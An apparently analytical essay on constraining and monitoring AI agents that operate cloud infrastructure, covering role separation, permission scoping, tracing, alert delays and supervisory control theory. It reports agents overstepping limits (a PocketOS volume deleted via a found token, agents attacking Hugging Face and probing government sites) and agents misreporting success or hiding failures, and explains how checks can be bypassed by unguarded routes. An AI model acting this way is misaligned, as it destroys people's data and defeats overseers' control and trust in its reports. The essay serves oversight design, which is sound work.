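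The Observer can pursue a mistaken theory through any number of Probe commands without changing anything. The limit on when a change can happen is weaker. Yang and colleagues describe the Executor as available only after enough evidence has accumulated, but the Observer, a language model, decides when there is enough. The firm limits are the division of roles and the command filter. An operator could strengthen the division by giving the Probe and the Executor separate service accounts, so that the API server would enforce it even if AOI's own routing failed.

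The researchers tested AOI on 86 tasks from the AIOpsLab benchmark, in which an agent must detect a fault, locate it, explain its cause or repair it. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, AOI solved 58.1% of the tasks. STRATUS, an earlier system of several cooperating agents, solved 43.0% with the same model, and the benchmark's plain reference agent solved 14.7%. Of the 13 repair tasks, AOI solved seven, STRATUS three and the reference agent one.

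The paper's headline result for AOI is higher, at 66.3% against 41.9% for STRATUS, with both using the open model Qwen3-14B. This score counts a task as solved if any of five independent runs solves it. That is fair for diagnosis, where a failed attempt does little harm, but it overstates repair performance, because on a live system each failed attempt would already have changed something before the next one began. In single runs AOI averaged 38.6% overall and repaired three of the 13 faults, compared with two for STRATUS. AOI detected one of the faults, a service that had been scaled to zero, in all five runs but repaired it in only two.

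Yang and colleagues credit the separation for much of the improvement. They argue that it forces the agent to gather evidence before it acts, and they saw STRATUS corrupt the system's state with premature repairs. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. AOI also handles memory differently and compresses its evidence, and either could account for part of the gain. They tested the effects of additional training and diagnostic prompts, but a version of AOI that lacked only the separation would have been more informative here.

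The choice of model also seems to matter a good deal for repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in the plain reference agent, solved ten of the 13 repair tasks, more than AOI did with either of its smaller models. All these scores count successful repairs, not how many harmful commands the filter stopped or let through, so AOI's results are better evidence that separation is compatible with good performance than that it makes a cluster safer.

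In one successful run, AOI repaired several databases that could not start because someone had removed the storage definition they needed. It found the cause, recreated the definition, deleted the databases' stuck storage requests and restarted everything in about 19 minutes. Deleting those requests was safe because no storage had yet been attached to them. For a database in normal use, deleting the same kind of record can destroy the data. A filter that recognises commands by their pattern cannot distinguish the two cases unless someone adds a check on the state of the storage.

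### Why permissions end up too broad

The operations an agent will need are hard to list in advance, because the faults worth giving to an agent are often the ones nobody foresaw. For example, the version of its write policy that AWS published on 23 June 2026 listed only ten operations, including resizing a group of machines, updating a running service and modifying a database. The list did not include adding a network route or a firewall rule, so the agent could not have repaired either of Takayama's faults under that policy. Eight weeks later AWS replaced the ten operations with the near-total grant. It may have concluded that a short list would too often leave the agent unable to help.

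The list of supported operations then became the obstacle. The missing firewall rule that the agent could not handle in August came from a demonstration in AWS's collection of samples, so it was not an unusual fault. The agent's read permissions have also grown. By July the ready-made policy for investigations had reached at least its ninth version, and Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) reports that the eighth and ninth versions added access to billing data and details of private network links.

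Convenience also favors broad access. When Takayama let AWS's console create the role for making changes, the console attached the broad policy, and anyone who wants a narrower policy has to write it. Snowflake's agents start with all of their user's privileges. At PocketOS, the page for creating tokens did not make the narrower choice clear.

Mistakes in setting permissions also lead people to grant too much access. If a permission is too narrow, something fails immediately and somebody widens it. AWS had to publish a template in October because some customers' roles lacked settings that the agent needed, and its directed actions failed when it requested credentials. A permission that is too broad causes no error message, so it goes unnoticed until an agent or an attacker uses it.

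Per-task grants, such as AWS's session policies, are the most promising answer to this problem. The operator doesn't have to predict every fault, because the agent receives each permission when a repair requires it. Podala Narasimha's gateway adds a useful precaution by tying each approval to a fingerprint computed from the exact tool and arguments, so an agent with approval to set twelve copies can't use it to set one. The approval also expires.

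The drawback of per-task grants is that somebody must be available to approve each request and must understand the fault well enough to judge it. Such a person may be hard to find in the middle of the night. The agent also writes the request and usually the explanation for it. Per-task grants are valuable because they guarantee that the agent does only what the person approved, but a mistaken diagnosis can still lead to the wrong repair within the approved limits.

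Podala Narasimha would avoid many such grants by having the agent submit edits to the declared state for review, much as in AWS's arrangement with a coding agent. The agent then needs no write access to the cluster for these edits. Changes it makes directly would be automatic in development, automatic with a notification in staging, and subject to approval in production. Deletion would need approval outside production, and in production the API server would refuse it. Waiting for review or approval is sensible for a bad release that can wait ten minutes, but it is slower than a direct change when customers already can't pay.

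### What a read-only agent can still expose

An agent with no write permissions can still do harm, because it can use some of what it reads to gain access. A cluster stores passwords and keys in records called Secrets, and an agent that can read them can log in elsewhere as a user with wider permissions. Podala Narasimha excludes Secrets even from his read-only roles. He also excludes creating new service account tokens and running commands inside a container, since either can lead to wider access.

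The boundary is less clear on the cloud side. Since August, AWS customers have been able to give the agent's investigation role permission to decrypt data. Decrypting data changes no resource, and an investigation may well need it, but it can put protected data into the model's context as readable text. Ordinary logs are also a risk because programs sometimes write passwords or customers' details into them. AWS warned in June that its agent does not filter out personal information when it summarises its findings, and it recommends removing such information before storing the logs.

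An exposed secret does most damage if it can leave the system, so network limits complement permissions. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can connect only to the gateway, the service that looks up internet addresses, and the provider of its language model. A malicious instruction to send a password to an attacker's server would fail even if the agent tried to follow it. However, the connection to the model provider has to stay open, and anything in the agent's context is sent there by design.

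He therefore keeps passwords out of the context. The tool servers fetch and use the passwords but never include them in their output. This makes some faults harder to diagnose. An agent that can't see either credential can't easily investigate a mismatch between them, which is the sort of fault that began the trouble at PocketOS. A tool could compare the two and return only whether they match, but somebody has to foresee the need and build it, so unforeseen faults are still a problem, though a milder one.

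### When a permitted action is wrong

Rules on arguments limit the mistakes an agent can make, and the rule against zero copies is clearly worth having. But each rule has to be maintained and kept consistent with the others. Podala Narasimha warns that policies spread over several tools can become inconsistent, and his own samples conflict in two places. His permissions table lets agents change a development environment without approval, but his sample gateway policy refuses scaling outside production because it has no clause for it. The table also allows deletion in development with approval, but the sample admission rule forbids it. Both conflicts are safe because they block actions the table allows, but an operator can't count on that with more rules and more authors.

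Even a consistent set of rules doesn't account for the circumstances of an action. Cutting the checkout service from ten copies to five may be sensible on a quiet Tuesday night but start an outage on a busy Saturday morning. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

To tell Tuesday from Saturday, the API server would need data on current traffic and the condition of the database. Kubernetes' built-in admission rules use the request and stored records, which contain neither. An operator can have the server call an outside program that looks up these measurements, but every write action then waits for that program. If the program stops responding during an outage, the server must either reject all changes, including the one that would end the outage, or let them through unchecked.

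## What does monitoring reveal about an agent, and how late?

A company's monitoring system usually already measures how busy its infrastructure is at a given time. Collecting these measurements there doesn't delay the agent's requests, but they arrive late and may not explain why the agent acted as it did.

### What each kind of record shows

Suppose the agent raises the number of checkout copies from ten to fifteen. Four kinds of record can contain evidence of the change.

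| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | The number of copies and checkout's speed, before and after | Who made the change |
| Logs | Messages that the agent, its tools and checkout wrote at the time | Anything no programmer chose to write down |
| Trace | The order and duration of the agent's model calls and tool calls | Steps that nobody set up to be recorded |
| Audit log | The account that sent the request, the time and the server's decision | The alarm and the model output that led to the request |

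Metrics are numbers sampled at regular intervals, so they take little storage and work well for alerts. Logs and traces mostly come from the programs themselves. The Kubernetes audit log is harder for an agent to avoid because the API server writes it. A change made through the API server appears there even if the agent took a route its developers never expected. But operators choose how much detail to keep. At the basic setting, the log records that the agent's account changed the number of copies of a program, but not the new number.

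Most of this machinery predates agents. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) argue that traditional monitoring tracks processors, memory, disks and networks, while an agent's operator needs to know what the agent observed, which action it proposed, what the policy decision was, which tool ran and what happened next. They call this decision lineage. Their paper presents a design and no experiments, but the list is a useful test of whether a company's records are good enough. In the checkout example, none of the four records covers the whole list on its own.

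### How one trace joins the steps

A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation and when it started and ended. Every span contains the trace's identifier and, except for the first, the identifier of the span that caused it. When one program calls another, it passes both identifiers along. Cloudflare has a gateway that relays requests to language models, and its manual, *OpenTelemetry*, describes this process. The application sends a 32-character trace identifier and a 16-character parent identifier with its request, and the gateway records the model call under the application's trace.

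For the checkout change, a full trace could be built up like this:

1. The alarm about slow checkout opens the trace.
2. A span for the agent's run names the agent, its version and the model it uses.
3. Each model call gets a span with the amount of text that went in and came out and, if the operator has switched this on, the text itself.
4. The tool call gets a span with the tool's name, its arguments (fifteen copies of checkout) and its duration.
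5. The tool server sends the request to the API server and adds the response to its span. Kubernetes returns an identifier for the audit record with each response, so the tool server can store that too and link the trace to the audit log.
6. If a person approved the change, another span records who approved it, when, and exactly which arguments that person saw.

If every log entry carries a trace identifier, an engineer can start from one entry and find the others in the same sequence. Willem Berroubache, a security architect at the telecoms company Orange, gives an example in an article for CNCF. His team was developing agents on Kubernetes that detect and respond to security threats. In every log entry, the agents recorded the trace identifier, their identity and the tools they called. When a colleague asked about an automated decision, the team pulled every entry with that identifier and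 went through the whole sequence in about fifteen minutes. Berroubache thinks it would otherwise have taken a day, though this is his own estimate for a single decision. Without a shared identifier, an engineer has to match entries by time and account, which becomes unreliable when several agents are working at once.

Orange's team also keeps each agent's instructions and tool list in version control, so an engineer can look up which instructions applied at the time of a decision, even if somebody has edited them since.

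Operators can also check the trace and the audit log against each other. If the audit log contains a write under the agent's account that matches no tool call in any trace, either the agent acted outside its usual tools or somebody else used its credentials, and either case deserves an alert.

### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

Records from different suppliers are easier to join if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats and software for metrics, logs and traces, has been defining such names for AI systems. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* calls the operation of running an agent "invoke_agent" and a tool call "execute_tool". The specification requires the names of the operation and the model's provider. It calls for the agent's name, identifier and version where available, and recommends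 recording which model answered and how much text it processed. Recording the agent's instructions and messages is opt-in, so a program can follow the specification fully without recording any of the text the model read or wrote.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. When Wang checked on 21 August, their status was "Development" and the repository had no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains the old pages. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timetable for a stable version.

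According to Greptime's history of OpenTelemetry's conventions, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 changed how tool-call spans are named. An alert that searches for an old name can stop matching anything without producing an error. To avoid sudden breakage, OpenTelemetry asks older software to keep using the old names unless its operator chooses the new ones, so one company can have both sets in use.

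Cloudflare presents its gateway's fields as following OpenTelemetry's conventions, but it names the provider field "gen_ai.model.provider", while the specification uses "gen_ai.provider.name". Cloudflare also lists prompts and responses among the data it exports, whereas OpenTelemetry excludes them by default.

OpenTelemetry's specification has no operation for human approval, which is a more important gap for oversight. Wang's summary of the later version, which adds planning and workflows, doesn't list one either. An operator who wants approvals in the trace therefore has to invent a field for them, and another company's software won't be able to interpret it.

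Traces are still worth collecting despite these problems. Wang, whose employer sells a gateway that exports them, recommends pinning the version in use and testing the fields that actually arrive. A good test for an infrastructure agent would be to have it make one harmless change, then check whether the trace shows every step from the alarm to the API server's response.

Someone also has to add the recording code to each framework that developers use to build agents. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial engineering work for every new framework. In November the project was testing whether a team of agents could do much of it. The agents inspect the framework, propose a plan and write the code. Engineers review the plan and the code, and a program called Weaver checks the resulting records.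 Weaver can't check operations that produce no records, so the engineers still need to look for those.

### Why the agent acted

A trace can show that the agent read three log lines and a chart of response times before the model's output named the scaling tool, but not why the model produced that output instead of another. This is one reason an agent is not observable in control theory's stricter sense. Wang states that spans do not expose a model's private reasoning and that they cover only the steps somebody has instrumented. For instance, a gateway for model calls does not record a command the agent ran locally.

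The next best thing is a record complete enough for an investigator to reconstruct what information the agent had. Sharma and Shah want the system to store which documents the agent retrieved and, where a program condensed them, the source text and the program's version. This would matter a good deal for a system such as AOI, whose Observer reads only a condensed version of the evidence. An engineer with only the raw logs might think the Observer ignored an obvious error message that in fact never reached it.

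*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) points out that identical inputs to an agent produce a range of behaviours instead of one fixed output. Running the model repeatedly on the same input can therefore show how often the agent makes a certain choice, which is useful for deciding whether to trust it again, but it can't show why the agent made that choice in the original run.

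Keeping the full text of messages in a trace also copies any passwords or customers' details in the agent's context into a second system with its own users. If the operator leaves the text out, the trace contains mostly names, sizes and timings, and it may be impossible to tell what misled the agent. Wang advises companies to decide in advance what to capture, what to filter out, who may read it and how long to keep it. For agents that can change production, I expect most companies to need the text for at least the steps before a write action.

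An agent's own account can't replace such a record, as the PocketOS apology showed. Steinder and Franke cite research in which capable agents under pressure reported success they had not achieved or hid evidence of failure. They conclude that the platform has to keep the record, because the agent's account is unreliable. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) similarly propose a layer between agents and their tools that produces audit events whatever the agent reports. If an agent reports that checkout has recovered, an engineer should verify this against checkout's metrics. Telemetry can also mislead the agents that read it, because some of its text comes from outside the company.

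### Successful calls and late errors

Monitoring systems are good at detecting failed calls, but an agent's mistakes often occur in calls that succeed. *AI agent observability*, published by Sentry, which sells monitoring software, describes a request that returned a success code after 4.2 seconds, even though the third of the agent's five model calls had picked the wrong tool. The tool returned outdated information, which the model then summarised accurately. Imoh (2026), in *What Is AI Observability?*, likewise notes that dashboards can show every service as healthy while the AI's answer is wrong.

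At the shop, the API server reports success once it has stored the new number of copies, even if the extra copies overload the database. Orange's carefully designed system has the same limit. Its alerts cover problems such as slow tool servers, long queues and policies that fail to load, which Berroubache contrasts with complaints that an agent "gave a weird answer". These alerts are precise and easy to act on, but a mistaken change that is well-formed and permitted wouldn't trigger any of those he lists.

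To catch a change that returns a success code but fixes nothing, somebody has to define a good result. OpenTelemetry's conventions include an event for recording an evaluation's score and explanation, but Wang stresses that a separate program or person has to do the evaluating. For scaling, the rule could be that ten minutes after the change, checkout must respond within half a second. This is much better than relying on the success code, but it can still give the wrong verdict. Checkout may speed up because traffic fell overnight, and the agent's useless change is then counted as a repair.

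Errors that surface many steps later are harder still to diagnose. Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, argues that an agent's early decisions affect everything after them, so mistakes compound over a long task. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes at its third step that the latest release is to blame. It restores the previous version, finds an old setting missing, adds it, and then adjusts two other services to match. Checkout fails at step forty. Each step from the fourth onwards makes sense given the one before. A person can work backwards through a good trace, but no field in it marks step three as wrong, so they have to recognise the mistake themselves.

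The harm may also appear after the task has ended. If the agent cuts checkout to five copies on Tuesday night, the trace ends while the service is still healthy, and the failure on Saturday morning is recorded in a new trace. IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb* describes a view, sold by the monitoring company Honeycomb, that joins several traces and links agents' steps to effects elsewhere in the system. This should help with such cases, although the article relays the company's description and reports no test.

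Tracing an outage back to something an agent did days earlier requires that the trace of that action still exists. Companies with heavy traffic often keep only a sample of their traces, and OpenTelemetry specifies which fields should be available at the time of the sampling decision. Sampling is fine for estimating average speed, but it is a poor choice for an agent's write actions because a discarded trace may be the one that explains the outage.

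### Can monitoring prevent anything?

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, argues that monitoring cannot block the action it is recording, because an effect must at least begin before there is anything to record. Monitoring also can't fail safely, because the agent carries on unrecorded when it breaks down. A compulsory check that breaks down can instead block every action until somebody repairs it.

Fatmi, of Faramesh Labs, proposes such a check. It first converts each action to a standard form, so that two differently worded requests for the same change look identical. A function then takes the converted action, the current policy and the state of the system, and returns "permit", "defer" or "deny". The action runs only if the answer is "permit". In tests with artificial requests on a single laptop-class machine, the prototype took about 2.2 milliseconds for a typical decision and under 10 milliseconds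 for 95% of them. The design does not try to judge whether the agent's intention was correct. None of the listed attempts to get round the check succeeded, yet by the paper's own measure about 0.07% of attempts in normal operation ran without valid authorisation, which Fatmi attributes to faults introduced by the test.

Fatmi's central argument is right almost by definition, because monitoring can't prevent an action that goes ahead without waiting for its result. Fatmi also claims that monitoring records can't show whether a different policy would have blocked an action. This claim is weaker, because a company can record the proposed action, the policy version and the relevant measurements before the tool runs. Faramesh itself has a "shadow mode" that evaluates and records actions without enforcing the result, which is hard to distinguish from good monitoring.

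An alert can stop an agent's next action if it goes to a system that acts on it automatically. This is the main reply to Fatmi, who accepts that monitoring can trigger alerts but dismisses them as advisory. An alert that only sends a message lets the agent continue until somebody reads it, but if the alert revokes the agent's service account, the API server will refuse the agent's next request. Cruz argues for this sort of closed loop, in which a separate layer uses observations from a running task to change the steps that follow, though he too thinks ordinary monitoring tools cannot do this alone.

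How much harm responding to an alert can prevent depends on how the harm is spread over the agent's actions. When an agent keeps adding and removing copies, each change does a little damage, so stopping it after the third prevents most of the harm. The deletion at PocketOS took a single request and nine seconds, so no alert about that request could have saved the volume.

### How many changes fit into the delay

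An alert stops the next action only if it arrives before the next action. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a monitoring system needs 30 seconds to collect data, 5 minutes to confirm an alert and 10 minutes to get a response. The confirmation period is there because a brief spike shouldn't wake an engineer, so the rule waits to see whether the problem lasts. The response includes reading the alert, working out that the agent is responsible and revoking its access. The total delay is

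30 + 300 + 600 = 930 seconds.

An agent that makes one change every 2 seconds completes 465 changes in those 930 seconds. Of these, 15 happen during collection, 150 during confirmation and 300 while people respond.

With instant data collection, the agent would still make 450 changes before being paused. If software instead paused the agent as soon as the alert was confirmed, that number would fall to 165. Also cutting the confirmation period to one minute would reduce it to 45, but the system would then pause the agent for more false alarms, possibly in the middle of a repair.

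One change every 2 seconds is fast for a single agent, which has to wait for its model at every step. The AOI repair described earlier took about 19 minutes, longer than the whole delay here. But thirty agents each making one change a minute reach the same combined rate, and so can one agent that writes and runs a script. At one change every ten minutes, an agent would complete only one or two before somebody stopped it. Slowing the agent down can therefore prevent as many changes as speeding up the alert.

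The calculation starts when the harm becomes measurable, which may be long after the mistake. If the error takes an hour to affect any metric, the agent makes another 1,800 changes in that time. The calculation also assumes that somebody has written an alert for this kind of error.

### Discovery in practice

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how long a company can take to discover what its agents have done, although neither involved infrastructure agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the first, published in August, its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

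The dates for the second incident are less exact. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites during the summer, and OpenAI had disclosed this by 25 September. A company may know about an incident for some time before announcing it, so the time between the probing and the disclosure is only an upper limit on how long discovery took.

A fifteen-minute response is realistic only for errors that an alert already covers. For other errors, the delay lasts until somebody notices the damage and connects it to the agent. In the Hugging Face case, the organisation under attack disclosed the incident four days before the operator traced it to its own agents. Two incidents can't establish a typical delay, and an operator watching one cluster has an easier task than a laboratory running many experiments.

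## What can a meta-controller enforce in principle?

The idea of one controller supervising another comes from research on self-adaptive software, which changes its own configuration while it runs. Such software usually repeats four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute), using a shared store of knowledge about the system. Kubernetes' autoscaling and self-repair are limited versions of this loop (Mendonça, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2019, *Developing Self-Adaptive Microservice Systems*).

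The structure of a control loop is normally fixed. *Micro-controllers* (Siqueira, Ferrari and colleagues, 2020) proposed a second controller, called a meta-controller, that rebuilds the first while it runs. Its example is a phone app that adjusts the ringtone and vibration to the owner's situation. The app can distinguish nine situations when all its sensors work, but if the GPS fails, it can no longer recognise three of them, including jogging. The meta-controller then replaces the part that recognises situations with one that doesn't need GPS. The meta-controller doesn't approve or refuse individual changes of volume.

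Writers on AI agents now use similar names for programs that approve or refuse individual actions. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a "meta-agent" with a view of the whole system. In its example, two agents share a budget of $100,000 and can exceed it by spending at the same moment, even if neither breaks its own rules. If they have to submit proposals to the meta-agent first, it can refuse the one that would exceed the budget. A meta-controller in the broad sense can therefore block a controller's actions or replace the controller, and control theory has results about both.

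### Which events can a supervisor block?

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys a theory of systems that change through separate events, such as a machine breaking down or a packet getting lost. A supervisor follows the events and, after each one, decides which controllable events may happen next. It cannot prevent uncontrollable events. A request to delete the checkout service is controllable if every such request has to pass a check, such as a permission or admission rule. A disk failure or a rush of customers is uncontrollable.

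Whether a supervisor can enforce a rule depends on three sets. L contains every sequence of events that can physically occur. K contains the sequences that the rule permits, along with all their beginnings, so that a half-finished sequence counts too. Σᵤ contains the uncontrollable events. The controllability condition is

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K.

In words, if a history is permitted and an uncontrollable event could happen next, the history with that event added must also be permitted. Ramadge and Wonham show that a supervisor can hold the system to exactly K if and only if this condition is met.

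The rule "never delete a volume before verifying its backup" meets the condition. The supervisor can't make a verification succeed, so a successful verification is uncontrollable, but adding one to a permitted history never breaks the rule. Deletion is controllable because it goes through the provider's interface, where the supervisor checks each request. The supervisor enforces the rule by refusing deletion until the backup has been verified.

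Now suppose the agent also has a second credential that lets it reach the storage system directly, bypassing the check. Call a deletion by this route x. The supervisor can't block x, so x belongs to Σᵤ. Before anything has happened, the history is empty and permitted. But x could come next, and a history of x alone breaks the rule, so the condition fails at the first step.

Ramadge and Wonham show that when a rule fails the condition, a supervisor can always enforce a unique largest part of it, though that part may be empty. In this case it is empty, so better logic in the supervisor would not help. Someone has to withdraw the second credential or put a check on the second route.

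The PocketOS case was slightly different because the agent found the token in a file rather than starting with it. Suppose x becomes possible only after the agent reads that file, and the supervisor can block the read. The supervisor can then enforce the rule by blocking the read until somebody has verified the backup. This is stricter than the rule itself, since reading a file deletes nothing, but the read is the last step the supervisor can block. It would also need a check on the machine where the agent runs, which a cloud provider normally doesn't control.

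Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the same need to act early with a cat and a mouse in a maze. The supervisor must keep the two animals from being in the same room, and it can shut every door except one that the cat uses. It therefore has to keep the cat away from that door while the mouse is on the other side. In the solution they compute, when either animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other one in.

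A supervisor could satisfy many rules trivially by forbidding every controllable event. The goal in supervisory control theory is therefore to find the supervisor that forbids as little as possible while still enforcing the rule (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*).

### Applying the theory to an agent's tool calls

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply this theory to agents built on language models. The supervisor can refuse any tool call the agent proposes, but tool results and human decisions are uncontrollable. Their model also tracks what the agent's actions use up. Each deployment uses up one approval, so deployments can never outnumber approvals, however persuasive an injected instruction is.

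The same bookkeeping would improve the backup rule. As stated, the rule lets one verification justify any number of later deletions, including those of other volumes. If each verification produces a single mark naming the volume, and deleting that volume uses up the mark, the agent needs a new verification before each deletion.

Gu and Zhu analyzed an agent that releases new software and found that a release can go live after the company has frozen all releases. This happens if an incident prompts the freeze after a rollout has started and nothing can stop the rollout by then. Safe deployment therefore requires a second step that the supervisor can still refuse, which a two-phase rollout provides.

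Gu and Zhu also found that the supervisor that forbids least can cause an agent to make more model calls than a stricter one. In the classic theory, a forbidden event doesn't happen, but an agent receives an error message and may propose the same thing again, which takes another model call. A permissive supervisor may let the agent reach a point where it keeps making requests that the supervisor has to refuse, while a stricter one keeps it away from that point. The difference in the number of calls has no upper limit. Their method for choosing the stricter supervisor uses an estimate of what the agent is likely to propose, but safety does not depend on that estimate being right.

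The proof establishes safety for the model, and this carries over to the running system only under four assumptions. Broadly, the model must track the running system faithfully, and no action or event may bypass the supervisor. The second credential violates the no-bypass assumption. The proof also doesn't cover harm from the contents of a permitted call, such as a password in its arguments.

### What must the supervisor be able to observe?

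A supervisor that can block an event may still lack the information to decide when to block it. Control theory uses "observability" more narrowly than monitoring engineers do. In *On observability of discrete-event systems*, Lin and Wonham (1988) asked whether the events that reach a supervisor are enough for it to enforce a particular rule.

Let P(s) be the part of the history s that reaches the supervisor, with the unobserved events left out. *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019) gives the condition in a compact form. Take two histories s and s′ that look the same to the supervisor, so that P(s) = P(s′), and a controllable event e. Then

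if se ∈ K, s′ ∈ K and s′e ∈ L, then s′e ∈ K.

In words, if the rule permits e after one history, it must permit e after any other permitted history that looks the same to the supervisor, provided e can happen there. The supervisor has the same information in both cases, so it can't allow e in one and refuse it in the other. When information is incomplete, a supervisor can enforce exactly K if and only if K meets both this condition and the controllability condition.

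In the backup example, suppose a program reports to the supervisor when it finishes writing a backup. A separate job then tries to restore the backup, but records the result only on its own disk. The supervisor receives "backup finished" whether or not the restore worked, but the rule permits deletion only if it did, so the rule is not observable. If the supervisor allows deletion in both cases, it will sometimes allow one before the backup has been verified. To be safe, it has to refuse every deletion, including legitimate ones, and the company keeps paying for storage it no longer needs.

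Fixing this takes less work than a second credential would, because the restore job only has to send its result to the supervisor. The job must send it directly, because a report from the agent could be false.

Wonham and colleagues explain that under partial observation there may also be no single least restrictive supervisor, only several solutions that each permit something the others forbid. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two vehicles share a one-way track of four sections and must never occupy the same section at once. The supervisor receives no signal when a vehicle passes from the first section to the second. The solution they compute holds the second vehicle at the station until the first vehicle reaches the last section, even though the first section is empty well before then.

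Whether late information is dangerous depends on what it reports. A "backup verified" message that arrives five minutes late only delays the deletion by five minutes, but a "backup damaged" message with the same delay may arrive after the supervisor has allowed a deletion that it should have refused.

A meta-controller may also have to cause events, such as returning the checkout service to ten copies, but the classic supervisor can only permit or forbid them. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, extend the theory so that a supervisor can force certain events, which then pre-empt uncontrollable ones. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) covers the case where the supervisor doesn't observe everything. But a forced repair must still come before the harm, and the basic theory records only the order of events, not the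 time between them.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Time matters most when each action is allowed on its own but a series of them can lead to trouble. The Simplex architecture handles such cases by replacing the controller. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts lists.

Suppose an unverified program sorts quickly and a verified one sorts slowly. A verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. It then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that even a person could take the fast program's place.

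A flight controller needs a different test, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. The test only needs to check whether the simple controller could still keep the aircraft safe after the command. The states from which it could do so make up the recoverable region. A small trusted program, the decision module, rejects any command from the complex controller that might take the aircraft out of this region and allows the rest.

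Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex and optimises flight over a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses control laws from the older 747, which engineers had relied on for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits of what the second can handle.

For the checkout service, the agent could be the complex controller and an ordinary autoscaler with fixed limits could be the simple one. The recoverable region is then smaller than the set of states in which checkout still works. For example, a database with a few free connections is still working, but if ten new copies of checkout are already starting, the autoscaler may be unable to prevent an overload.

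The arrangement protects the service only from faults in the agent. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that safety depends on both the simple controller and the decision module running correctly. Sha requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the trusted parts. Giving the agent permission to edit the autoscaler's limits would violate this requirement.

### How early must the switch happen?

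The decision module has to act while there is still time for the rest of the process. Let T_detect be the time it takes to find out that the system is approaching a limit, T_switch the time it takes to remove the agent from control, and T_recover the time the simple controller then needs to stop the movement. If harm begins after T_harm, the requirement is

T_detect + T_switch + T_recover < T_harm.

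To turn this into a threshold, let m be the remaining distance to the limit and r the fastest rate at which the system can approach it. Harm can then begin after m/r at the earliest. Substituting this for T_harm gives

m > r × (T_detect + T_switch + T_recover).

Designers often handle the recovery time and the delay between decisions separately. The recoverable region covers the recovery time because it already allows for the system's inertia. For the delay, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common technique is to shrink the region by a margin based on the fastest rate of change and the length of one time step, and to switch as soon as the system is outside the smaller region. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* describes a more exact check, which computes at each step whether the complex controller could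 take the system out of the region before the next decision.

Suppose the checkout database accepts 500 connections and the copies the agent adds raise the number in use by at most 40 a minute. Measurements take 60 seconds to arrive, and revoking the agent's access takes another 15. Copies that are already starting keep opening connections at the same rate for 75 seconds after that. Over these 150 seconds, the number can rise by 100. The decision module therefore has to set its threshold below 400, even though a fifth of the database's capacity is still free at 400.

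If the agent runs a script that opens 400 connections a minute, the required margin grows to 1,000, twice what the database can accept, and no threshold is low enough. Even if the operator made measurement instant, the other 90 seconds would require a margin of 600, which is still too large. Limiting how fast the agent can add copies is more useful here, because it keeps r small enough for a workable threshold to exist.

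For an immediate deletion, T_harm is practically zero, so only a check before the request runs can help, as in supervisory control. A compulsory delay raises T_harm. Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, which gives even a person time to cancel.

### Which assumptions fail in a cloud system?

Neither theory requires the complex controller to behave well, so the agent's unpredictability is not a major obstacle. In one of Sha's examples, a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers has to be safe whatever the patient does. Gu and Zhu's guarantee holds for any sequence of proposals. The theories' assumptions about the system around the agent are much harder to meet.

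Supervisory control needs a list of the relevant events and where they can lead. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the possible failures of language-model agents are open-ended and that nobody can list them at design time. This is right, but a supervisor can still enforce some rules. It can refuse any action that is not on its list of events, though it will then also refuse repairs that nobody foresaw. A greater danger is an entry that covers too much, such as "run a script", because the supervisor records one event while the script can carry out a hundred.

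Model size is a further limit. Wonham and colleagues calculate that ten machines with five states each produce about 10 million combined states. Thirty services with five states each would produce about 10²¹. Researchers have found ways to divide up such problems or represent them compactly, but a complete model of a company's cloud is unrealistic. A model of one volume, its backup and the routes to deletion, however, is small enough to check by hand.

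Simplex also assumes that the system keeps behaving as it did when engineers worked out the recoverable region. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change a machine's dynamics so much that the original design no longer works. In a cloud, ordinary releases can do the same. If a new version of checkout opens twice as many connections per copy, the agent can use up 80 connections a minute instead of 40. The threshold then has to fall from 400 to 300, but nothing in the old decision module would show this.

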